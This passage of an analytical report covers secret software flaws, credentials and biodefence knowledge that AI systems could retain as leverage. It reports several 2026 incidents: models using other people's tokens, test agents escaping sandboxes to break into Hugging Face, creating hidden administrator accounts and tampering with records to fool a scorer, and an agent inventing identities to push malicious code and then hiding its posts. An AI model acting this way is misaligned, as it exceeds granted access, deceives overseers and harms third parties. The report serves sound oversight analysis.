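If the yearly rate of rediscovery *r* stays constant, the share of flaws that nobody else has found after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. The last row of this table uses an invented rate for comparison.

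| Yearly rediscovery rate | Still undiscovered by others after five years | Time until others have found half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.7% | 75% | About 12 years |
| 15% | 44% | About 4 years |
| 20% | 33% | About 3 years |
| 50% (invented) | 3% | 1 year |

At the 2017 rates, a collection of secret flaws would keep much of its value for years. A 90-day deadline once seemed safe because the chance that someone else would find a given flaw in that time was only about 1.4% at RAND's rate and about 5% at the 20% rate.

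AI has probably made these estimates much too low. Anthropic reports seeing more rediscovery as models improve, because another model is increasingly likely to find the same bug, but it gives no new yearly rate. Google's Project Zero, which looks for zero-days, has reached a similar conclusion. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in software where it once found a few a year. The team will cut its own deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

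Some of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger did not stay secret. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, found 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck worries that attackers will also find and use some of the flaws in the backlog before Anthropic gets to them.

Someone can hold more secret flaws even if each one stays secret for less time. The number held is roughly the number found per year multiplied by how many years each stays secret. To use invented numbers, a team that found five flaws a year, each staying secret for four years, would hold about 20. If it found 150 a year and each stayed secret for four months, it would hold about 50. But the team would have to keep replacing them, which makes the collection less useful as a long-term reserve. If a model wrote down one flaw and waited two years, that flaw would be less likely to still be secret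 than it would have been in 2017.

AI has also made the period just after a repair more dangerous. A patch shows which code has changed, so attackers can study it to work out what was wrong. Silvanovich now thinks it is reasonable to assume they can do this almost immediately. Anyone who is slow to install the update is then left with an unfixed flaw that is no longer secret.

### Flaws that governments keep

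Companies mostly hold unrepaired flaws because repair is slow, but governments also keep some on purpose. The United States decides which ones through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. When an agency discovers a flaw that isn't publicly known, representatives of several agencies weigh fixing it against using it for spying, police work or military operations. They consider how widely people use the software, how much damage the flaw could do, and how likely others are to find it. The rules, which the White House published in November 2017, favor disclosure unless there is an overriding reason for secrecy, and require a yearly review of any flaw the government keeps.

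The public can't tell how well this works. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in 2025 that the government had disclosed 39 flaws through the process in fiscal year 2023, but it did not publish how many it had kept. The NSA, one of the agencies with the most to gain from secret flaws, runs the process's secretariat. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) argues that the process doesn't weigh secrecy and safety evenly.

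Of the factors in this judgment, AI most changes the likelihood that others will find the flaw. A decision to keep a flaw secret might be defensible at a rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year and reckless at 50%. If the NSA's reported tests of Mythos on Microsoft's systems found new flaws, the agency would have to decide whether to keep secret flaws that another copy of the model could probably find too.

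The best-known failure of government secrecy about a software flaw was the theft of EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for Windows file-sharing software. According to the Washington Post, the agency used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, which had obtained the exploit, published it in April.

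Many organizations had not installed the patch by May, when attackers used EternalBlue to spread the WannaCry ransomware. It locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. The US government later blamed North Korea. In June the NotPetya attack, which the United States attributed to Russia's military, used the same exploit among other methods. The White House later estimated NotPetya's damage at more than $10 billion.

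Rediscovery rates don't measure this kind of loss. At RAND's rate, a secret flaw would have about a 75% chance of staying out of public view for five years, but a thief can take a whole collection at once. Using an exploit can also reveal it to others. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group had used tools related to the NSA's by March 2016, about a year before the leak. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt them from traces of an NSA attack.

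Anthropic's backlog of reports carries a similar risk of theft, though the company is trying to get the reported flaws fixed, while the NSA was trying to keep its flaw usable. A model that could get into the place where people store such flaws could also gain this kind of leverage without finding or remembering any itself.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had privately told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them. The agencies said the discoveries affect some systems in current use but "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

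Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI gave a little more detail in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). Each company says it discovered the weaknesses on its own, while testing models it had not released, and that they affect some of the methods that keep internet traffic secure. These are flaws in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods. They do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to make public and when.

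They did not name the affected algorithms, are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and have restricted access to the findings. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a post by Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, which had received a briefing. Prince advised people to assume that the warning covered anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two families that protect much of today's internet traffic. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a common version of RSA. Prince's advice and this report could both be right, since a method can become weaker without anyone being able to break it in practice.

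Anthropic has been more open about findings with less immediate consequences. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a simplified version of the common cipher AES, neither of which affected systems in use. In late November the company published theoretical results on lattices, the mathematics behind several post-quantum methods, after showing them to outside cryptographers and the government.

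The secrecy in December is easier to justify because nobody can repair these weaknesses with a single patch, and every organization that uses the affected methods has to replace them. A June executive order gives US agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems by mid-2027.

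The secret will probably not last until 2035. Two companies had already found weaknesses separately, although they have not said whether they found the same ones. They also note in their statement that American labs are not the only ones doing this research. Both companies are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Soghoian, citing Reuters, writes that the US National Security Agency has already made the labs shut down AI research on cryptography and has proposed rules for future work.

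Knowledge of the weaknesses could stay valuable even after everyone has switched. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. If the weaknesses make decryption practical, anyone who knows about them could read messages recorded years before the switch. The companies have not said whether decryption is practical.

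## Access and credentials kept after the task

Someone with an administrator's password can log in for as long as it works, without having to exploit a secret flaw before the maintainers repair it. Defensive work often involves giving a model such passwords, so the model could keep access as well as knowledge. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and UK AISI all reported models that took access nobody had meant to give them. None reported a model keeping this access to bargain with, but other agents later used some of the access left behind.

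### Why defenders need so much access

A model that checks software usually gets the source code, because flaws are easier to find there than in a compiled program. It may also need a map of the network, since a minor bug on a machine reachable from the internet may be more urgent than a serious bug on an isolated one. Repairs require more access, because installing updates, reading logs and disconnecting an infected machine usually require an administrator account, which can also create accounts and delete the logs.

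Penetration testing is defensive work in which a tester attacks a client's systems with the client's permission. The two agree beforehand on which systems the tester may attack. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) argue that AI agents are harder to hold to such limits than older tools, whose possible actions a person could list in advance. They warn that even an ordinary network scan could be catastrophic in a power plant because the equipment is so sensitive.

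Power plants and waterworks run on industrial control systems, the computers that open valves, start pumps and switch power lines. Operators often use these systems for decades and can rarely stop them for repairs, so manufacturers and contractors tend to keep remote connections for maintenance.

Access kept after a job ended has caused harm in this kind of work before. In 2000 Vitek Boden used radio equipment and his knowledge of the sewage control system in Maroochy Shire, Australia, to take control of pumping stations. He had recently left the firm that installed the system, and the local council had turned him down for a job. He released about 800,000 liters of raw sewage into parks and waterways.

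A forgotten account is dangerous even if its former user means no harm. In 2021 criminals got into the network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, through a remote-access account that the company no longer used but had never closed. Colonial shut the pipeline for several days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

AI agents will probably leave more of these accounts behind. One agent can create several accounts and keys in an afternoon, and no personnel office revokes its access when the session ends. Keys that expire automatically help, but an agent left running by mistake may be able to renew them. Hundreds of thousands of agents had already been deployed on GenAI.mil by May, too many to check by hand.

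### Borrowed tokens at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff used Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, for coding, data generation and other tasks, sometimes letting it work autonomously. They noticed that it aggressively acquired authentication tokens, the strings of characters that a program presents instead of a password.

Anthropic's system card for the model, a technical description published at release, gives two examples. In one, a user asked the model to submit a change to a code repository but gave it no way to log in. The model found a misplaced token, identified it as another person's, and used it. In the other, the user wanted an answer from an internal knowledge base, but the model had no tool for accessing it. The model found a token for the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, and used it to ask a chatbot there.

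Anthropic regarded this as over-eagerness. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* found no evidence that Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals it would pursue consistently, although the company was less sure about misbehavior that appears only in particular situations. Both examples fit the innocent explanation well, because the model used each token for the job at hand and neither example involves saving one for later. The model hardly needed to save the tokens, since they were already stored where a session could find them and would remain available to the next session unless somebody removed them.

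The examples also show that a client can't determine a model's access just from the permissions it granted. A company might give a model one narrow account and forget about the passwords in an old configuration file on the same machine.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's models took far more access in July 2026, during a test of their ability to attack software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to reach a hidden piece of text, called the flag. OpenAI put the agents in separate sandboxes without general internet access and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the agents' full ability.

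Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had solved 198 of them, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from this group. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They exploited a service that supplied them with software packages, and used it to reach the internet and leave messages for other agents. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's production workers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

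Some of the access outlasted the agents that had gained it. On June 26, before the attack, agents obtained administrator rights over OpenAI's package service, and one of them created a permanent account there. OpenAI found the account on July 5, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. By July 8, agents had found new ways to get online and exchange messages.

On July 19, agents running on a different internal model came across material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to give themselves administrator rights again. When OpenAI cleaned up the next day, it removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, but anyone with the leftover material could have made new ones until OpenAI replaced the underlying keys.

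This is probably the clearest published case of one model inheriting another's access. The two models had different training, and the later one could use what it found without sharing the earlier one's aims or even knowing them.

### Why the agents wanted credentials

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account of the agents' motives. The investigators were two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. During six days of work at OpenAI, they analyzed about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

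They had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Access to the automatic scorer, or information about it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| A broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
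| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours, but they believed OpenAI's scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. It did neither, so they could have submitted their answers and stopped, which would have spared Hugging Face.

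Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the labeling, was also one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The exact numbers are therefore not very reliable. The main finding, that most agents wanted to pass the test, is more reliable because it also fits the messages the agents sent each other.

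The 66 agents with a broader interest in credentials matter most for latent leverage. OpenAI similarly reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and started looking for access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is uncomfortably close to hoarding, because an agent that gathers passwords that will probably be useful later has already done much of what a hoarder would do, whatever its intentions.

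The agents posted the passwords on a board that all the other agents could read, and that OpenAI could also read once it looked, which suggests they were not keeping the passwords as leverage. The investigators found that the agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about evading people. The investigators describe no attempt to bargain with OpenAI or Hugging Face over the credentials and data the agents had taken. Some agents did tamper with records of their own actions, in small experiments meant to fool the scorer.

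Many agents recognized that they were outside their task, but no agent alerted a human. A few refused to take part, while others talked themselves into it, including one that reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Canceling credentials worked, at least for a while. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13, several noticed that their keys had stopped working, and one told the others that its line of attack no longer worked. Around the same time, agents regained administrator credentials for OpenAI's package service, and Wijk and colleagues don't know whether the agents used them. The investigation covered events only up to July 13, so OpenAI's own account is the only source for the July 19 episode, when a different model picked up what the earlier agents had left behind.

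The test conditions were unusual. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions. That is good news for most customers, but less reassuring for security teams, who often run models inside their own tools and may get versions with fewer restrictions.

### Accounts left for other agents

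UK AISI had a similar experience in the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to solve a security challenge inside a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters.

Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. The 21% is a poor guide to how Mythos 5 behaves elsewhere, because some runs had faulty instructions that made the challenge look unsolvable by permitted means, and most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

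That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press for approval. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. A human maintainer refused the change. The invented supporters resemble the accounts that pressed Lasse Collin to share control of XZ Utils, although that operation took years and this one took at most four days.

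The agent left some access behind, though it did not gain control of the project. It posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts and files it had left. Later agents found and used them. AISI and GitHub, the code-hosting site where much of this happened, afterwards removed what the agent had left.

AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete the challenge. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier goes further. He read the agents' instructions and thinks they broke no rules and only found loopholes, like a genie that grants a wish too literally. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone. Still, an agent that rewrites its posts when challenged has some idea that readers would object to them.

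The institute is also unsure when the agent realized it was dealing with real people. Anthropic has some evidence from incidents where its own tests were accidentally connected to the internet. When Anthropic altered one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and attacked anyway, so a mistaken belief in a simulation can't explain everything. However, Claude coordinated with other agents and concealed evidence in the British test, and it did neither in Anthropic's incidents.

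### The false police tip

The actions Anthropic disclosed on October 9 were mostly smaller, and some took place on ordinary public websites. In the best-known case, a model had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. One page concerned an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in the form on July 18, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

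Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

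A tip form gives its user no access worth keeping, and an invented sighting is an odd but understandable answer to a request for example tasks. Other actions in the same disclosure are more relevant. Bot Mutiny says that Claude models also exploited flaws on outside servers and bypassed restrictions to reach data available only for a fee. Anthropic reported that in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. As with the borrowed tokens, the model was trying to complete its task.

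The tip is relevant here mainly because it went unnoticed for so long. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about it on October 7, which was 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay unacceptable. If a model had created an account on an outside system the day the tip was sent, the account could have stayed open for those 81 days without anyone at Anthropic knowing to close it.

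### Using access and saving it

Each model in these incidents had a simpler reason to take the access than preparing for blackmail, because something was blocking its task. A model that wanted to bargain with its access later would also have good reason to hide it from whoever could cancel it, but the agents at OpenAI shared theirs with hundreds of others, and the agent in the British test advertised its accounts in public.

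An agent's run ends when its task does, but it may still gather access that other agents could use later. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that risked failing their own tasks to get information for others. Some even left behind small programs that sent information to the board after their own runs had ended. They did this to help other agents cheat on a test, which is far less serious than extortion, but it means nobody can assume that an agent will gather only what it can use itself.

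An innocent motive also does little to limit later misuse. Suppose the water company from the earlier example asks a model to test its pump controls. The model's account keeps logging out, so it creates a second one that doesn't, finishes the work and forgets to delete the extra account. A misaligned session that finds this account a year later can do as much with it as if the first session had left it there on purpose. The company's best protection is that a list of administrators would probably reveal the account, since the first session had no reason to hide it.

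Access is easier to remove than knowledge. The company can cancel an account in a minute, but a model may find the same flaw again even after the company deletes its notes. The company has to know that the account exists, though, and the OpenAI case shows how easily a cleanup can miss something.

### Terry Childs

Terry Childs, San Francisco's network engineer, built much of the fiber-optic network that carried most of the city's data traffic. Over the years he became the only person with the passwords to its central equipment. In July 2008, during a dispute with his managers, officials demanded the passwords. Childs refused to give them working ones, and the police arrested him.

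The network kept running, but for about twelve days the city could not administer it. Technicians were reluctant to force a reset of the equipment because doing so might have caused an outage. Childs gave the passwords to the mayor, Gavin Newsom, who visited him in jail. Childs argued that he had been protecting the network from people who should not have had its passwords. In 2010 a jury convicted him of denying the city access to its own system, and the judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

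Childs had leverage because nobody else could get into the network. If colleagues had held the same passwords, the city could have suspended him and changed the passwords that afternoon. The models in the 2026 incidents had considerable access, but nothing like his exclusive control. Once OpenAI and Hugging Face noticed the intrusions, they could still enter their own systems and shut the models out. A company that lets a model run its network for years, while the employees who understood the network retire, could come to depend on the model as San Francisco depended on Childs, even if the model does nothing wrong.

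Nobody found out how much power Childs had until there was a dispute, either. Before then, the network worked and his managers were presumably satisfied with that.

### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the United States attributes to the Chinese state, though China denies the connection. In February 2024, US agencies reported that the group had broken into communications, energy, transportation and water organizations. It had kept its access to some of them for at least five years but made little use of it. The agencies said the choice of targets did not fit ordinary spying, and concluded the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war.

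One victim was a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. The security company Dragos later reported that the intruders had been in the utility's network for more than 300 days. A utility that small has little worth spying on, so such a long intrusion is harder to explain as espionage.

This is much closer to latent leverage than anything in the 2026 AI incidents, because the group seems to have wanted the access for later use. The access may already have had some effect. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that, at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took the remarks as a warning.

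The group was hard to find partly because it preferred stolen accounts and the administrative tools already on the machines to its own software, so its activity looked like routine maintenance. An AI system that defends a utility would actually be doing routine maintenance, with expected logins and the normal tools, so a defender looking for unfamiliar accounts on the network would have no reason to investigate it.

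## Knowledge gained in biodefence work

What a model learns about biological weaknesses in biodefence work could stay dangerous for years, because many of them have no quick repair, whereas a forgotten account is easy to close. This knowledge would also be less certain than knowledge of a software exploit, because a model can run an exploit on a computer but needs a laboratory to find out whether a biological idea works.

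### What AI does in biodefence

One job is screening DNA orders. Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from specialized companies, which use software to compare each order with a database of sequences of concern. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the US think tank IFP, points out that an order reveals what someone wants to make and who they are. By its count, fewer than 50 people worldwide work full-time on this kind of security.

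AI also helps detect outbreaks by searching news reports, hospital records and wastewater measurements for unusual patterns. On December 31, 2019, the Canadian company BlueDot used such a system to warn its customers about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, several days before the World Health Organization's first public notice. A model that does this work well also learns which places would be slow to detect an outbreak.

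Another task is designing countermeasures, such as vaccines, drugs and disease-resistant crops. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 describes an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Independent experts estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams.

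Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model canceled out the specialists' advantage. With only six teams, this is weak evidence. If specialists and non-specialists were equally good, non-specialists would take both top places by chance one time in five. Every team also had AI, so the size of the specialists' usual advantage on this task is unknown.

Finally, models can test safeguards through red-teaming, which US agencies have recommended for biodefence since at least 2004, according to *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*. Red-teaming produces the most sensitive knowledge of all these tasks, because a successful test yields a list of what the safeguards failed to stop.

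### Slow repairs and untested ideas

A population without immunity to a disease has to wait much longer for a vaccine than computer users do for a software patch, which can reach millions of machines overnight. The first COVID-19 vaccines, developed in 2020, were the fastest in history, but they still took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first authorization, and much of the world waited longer for doses. Anyone who knew of a comparable weakness in advance could have exploited it throughout that time.

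Rediscovering a vulnerability also helps less in biodefence than in software, where it often leads to a repair. If there is no fix, a second discovery mostly increases the number of people who know about the vulnerability.

A model working only on a computer would have trouble telling which of the biological findings it kept secret were real. Anthropic could not test the biological designs that Mythos 5 produced in its evaluations, so it doesn't know whether they would work. Expert reviewers repeatedly made the model revise or withdraw plans that were too optimistic. Many of the ideas a model saved for later would probably be wrong.

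### The DNA-screening study

The best-documented case of a biological safeguard failing against AI began in 2023, when Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They used freely available protein-design tools to create altered versions of a harmful protein on a computer. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that nearly all the potentially harmful designs passed screening when the researchers sent them to four DNA companies.

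The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025), covered more than 70,000 designs based on 72 legally controlled proteins. One screening tool flagged only about 23% of the altered versions, according to *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025). After most suppliers updated their software, the tools caught 72% on average, and about 97% of the designs most likely to work as the original proteins do.

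The 23% figure describes a single tool, so it is not directly comparable with the 72%. The 97% figure matters most for safety, because a design that doesn't work is harmless even if it passes. About 3% of the most plausible designs still go undetected, and *Made-to-order bioweapons?* reports that the researchers warned the updated software was not foolproof. Nobody made any of these proteins in a laboratory, so the number that would have been harmful is unknown.

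Later work is mostly reassuring about the present. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (July 2026), Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues tested four updated screening tools on a harder version of the problem. Two performed well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. Wittmann and colleagues also cite laboratory experiments with harmless proteins, which suggest that current design tools may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and escape the updated screening. But they expect today's screening method to become less effective as design tools improve, and its possible replacements are not ready for use.

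An updated screening tool also checks only the orders that pass through it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* reports that US screening has been largely voluntary for decades, although binding rules are now gaining political support.

This case was easy in one way, because the safeguard that failed was software and the partners could patch it. Even so, the patch took ten months of confidential work. If the same exercise had uncovered a weakness in the human immune system, the partners might have had no fix to distribute after ten months.

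### Who may see the details

Horvitz's team had to decide what to do with its results long before the paper came out. At the workshop, Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council, read the team's draft and advised them not to distribute it. *Science* later rejected their first submission because it was too vague for other scientists to repeat the work, but the team wanted to prevent attackers from repeating it.

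The solution was tiered access, run by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains how it works. Data and code are sorted into several tiers by how hazardous they are. Researchers who want access tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant it. Approved users sign agreements that include a duty of confidentiality. IBBIS can release material once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organization would take over if IBBIS had to close. Microsoft gave the program an endowment so it would not depend on yearly funding.

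This lets outsiders verify more than Anthropic's published hashes do for software flaws, because a qualified scientist can read the sensitive material and check the result. It also relies heavily on one committee.

The people who ran the study's protein-design tools held the knowledge, as Anthropic's staff held Mythos Preview's bug reports, and the tools retained none of it. But if an approved researcher asked a language model to analyze the restricted files, copies could end up in the provider's logs or in notes that the model reads in later sessions, beyond the committee's control. Microsoft's description covers the people who apply for the data and does not mention AI models that might help them.

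### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use an existing type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing new types.

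In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, though it found this hard to establish with full confidence. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Its main reasons for placing the model below CB-2 were that Mythos 5 rarely came up with ideas that expert reviewers considered new, and that it had poor strategic judgment. The model sometimes noticed a flaw in a plan and carried on anyway. Anthropic also thinks the model can probably speed up a well-resourced team of experts and may already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas.

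The wording of CB-2 affects this result. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant threat actors, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out. Anthropic believes that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced threat actors, so the model would probably have met the old threshold. Mowshowitz objects that the new wording covers only replacing experts and omits other ways a model could contribute.

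Both thresholds measure how much a model could help a person who wants to cause harm. They are weak evidence of whether a model would hold back knowledge for its own purposes, but they are relevant to latent leverage because they roughly indicate how much dangerous knowledge a model has before anyone shows it anything confidential.

### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's main protection against people misusing this knowledge is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. In August 2026 the company disclosed that the classifiers had not been running on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during that time and produced about 133 million exchanges.

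The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging of what the classifiers would have blocked. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic says many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers covered by CB-1.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had typed. It marked 1,197 conversations as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful were potentially dual-use. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and developing a weapon would take sustained help.

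That seems plausible, but people read only 92 of the conversations, so the conclusion depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right ones. Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. It corrected its February risk report, which had not considered these platforms, and raised its rating of the chemical and biological risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

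A second failure occurred on the same platforms. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

This case shows that one setting can disable both filters and logs for most of a year without the developer noticing. Neither failure involved a model withholding anything, but many of the safeguards against latent leverage would also be filters and logs.

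### Vetted access for biologists

Blocking dangerous biology also blocks a lot of useful research. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. When Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, Anthropic sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced these handovers by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers most everyday health questions, but professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology still goes to the weaker model.

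Scientists who need models with looser restrictions on biology have to apply. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers verified professionals such access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. IntuitionLabs, a company that sells AI services to drug makers, describes the program as invitation-only. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* also describes work with the US government on access to Mythos-class models for life-science research. That effort had enrolled its first participants by August.

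OpenAI has a similar arrangement for selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* lists biosafety, security controls and intended use among the factors the company considers. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but the models still block help with weapons, and OpenAI monitors for abuse.

These programs determine who can use a model's knowledge of biology, but they don't reduce that knowledge. They also bring the least restricted models into the laboratories with the most valuable unpublished results. That is probably unavoidable if the models are to be useful there, but it means that the models need checking as well as the scientists.

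### Training and on-the-job knowledge

Suppose a health ministry asks a model to plan its vaccine supplies. The model learned in training how vaccines work and how diseases spread. On the job it also learns how many doses the ministry has and which region would run out first. The ministry can divide these details between sessions, for instance by giving one session the stock figures without the names of the regions, but it can't divide the knowledge from training, which every copy of the model already has.

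The two kinds of knowledge also stay useful for different lengths of time. Stockpile figures may be out of date within months, while facts about how a disease harms people stay true. Unpublished laboratory results are the most troublesome, because a model may be able to learn them only through biodefence work and they can remain useful indefinitely.

A model can also work out things it was never shown. Anthropic tested this with unpublished data from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. Models had one attempt, with no example results, to predict which altered versions of a harmless virus shell would assemble correctly. Using only its general knowledge and reasoning, Mythos 5 did better than a basic application of a specialized protein model. A model may therefore be able to guess some of the results that a client withholds from it.

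Another test measured what a model gains from earlier work. The models had to design RNA sequences to score well on a property nobody had explained to them. When Mythos 5 received reports and scores from eight earlier attempts, it improved on most measures. But it also got twelve times as much time and twice as much text to work with, so the reports may account for only part of the gain.

Limiting the knowledge a model gains from training requires decisions before training begins, such as who can obtain the most dangerous biological data. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit, favors tiered access to such data, with stronger protection for riskier data. Yassif considers it an open question whether controlling data about human pathogens would be enough or whether the controls would have to be much broader. For models that already have the knowledge, NTI's *A Framework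 for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* recommends matching access to each tool's risk, which restricts who can use the tool but doesn't change the knowledge it contains.

### Bruce Ivins

The best-known case of suspected betrayal by a biodefence insider is the anthrax attacks of 2001. That September and October, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually held Bruce Ivins responsible. Ivins, a microbiologist, had worked on anthrax vaccines for decades at the US Army's infectious-disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He had helped the FBI examine the evidence early in the investigation.

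Ivins killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so the case against him never went to trial. Investigators had previously focused on another scientist, Steven Hatfill, who was innocent and received a settlement worth about $5.8 million from the government.

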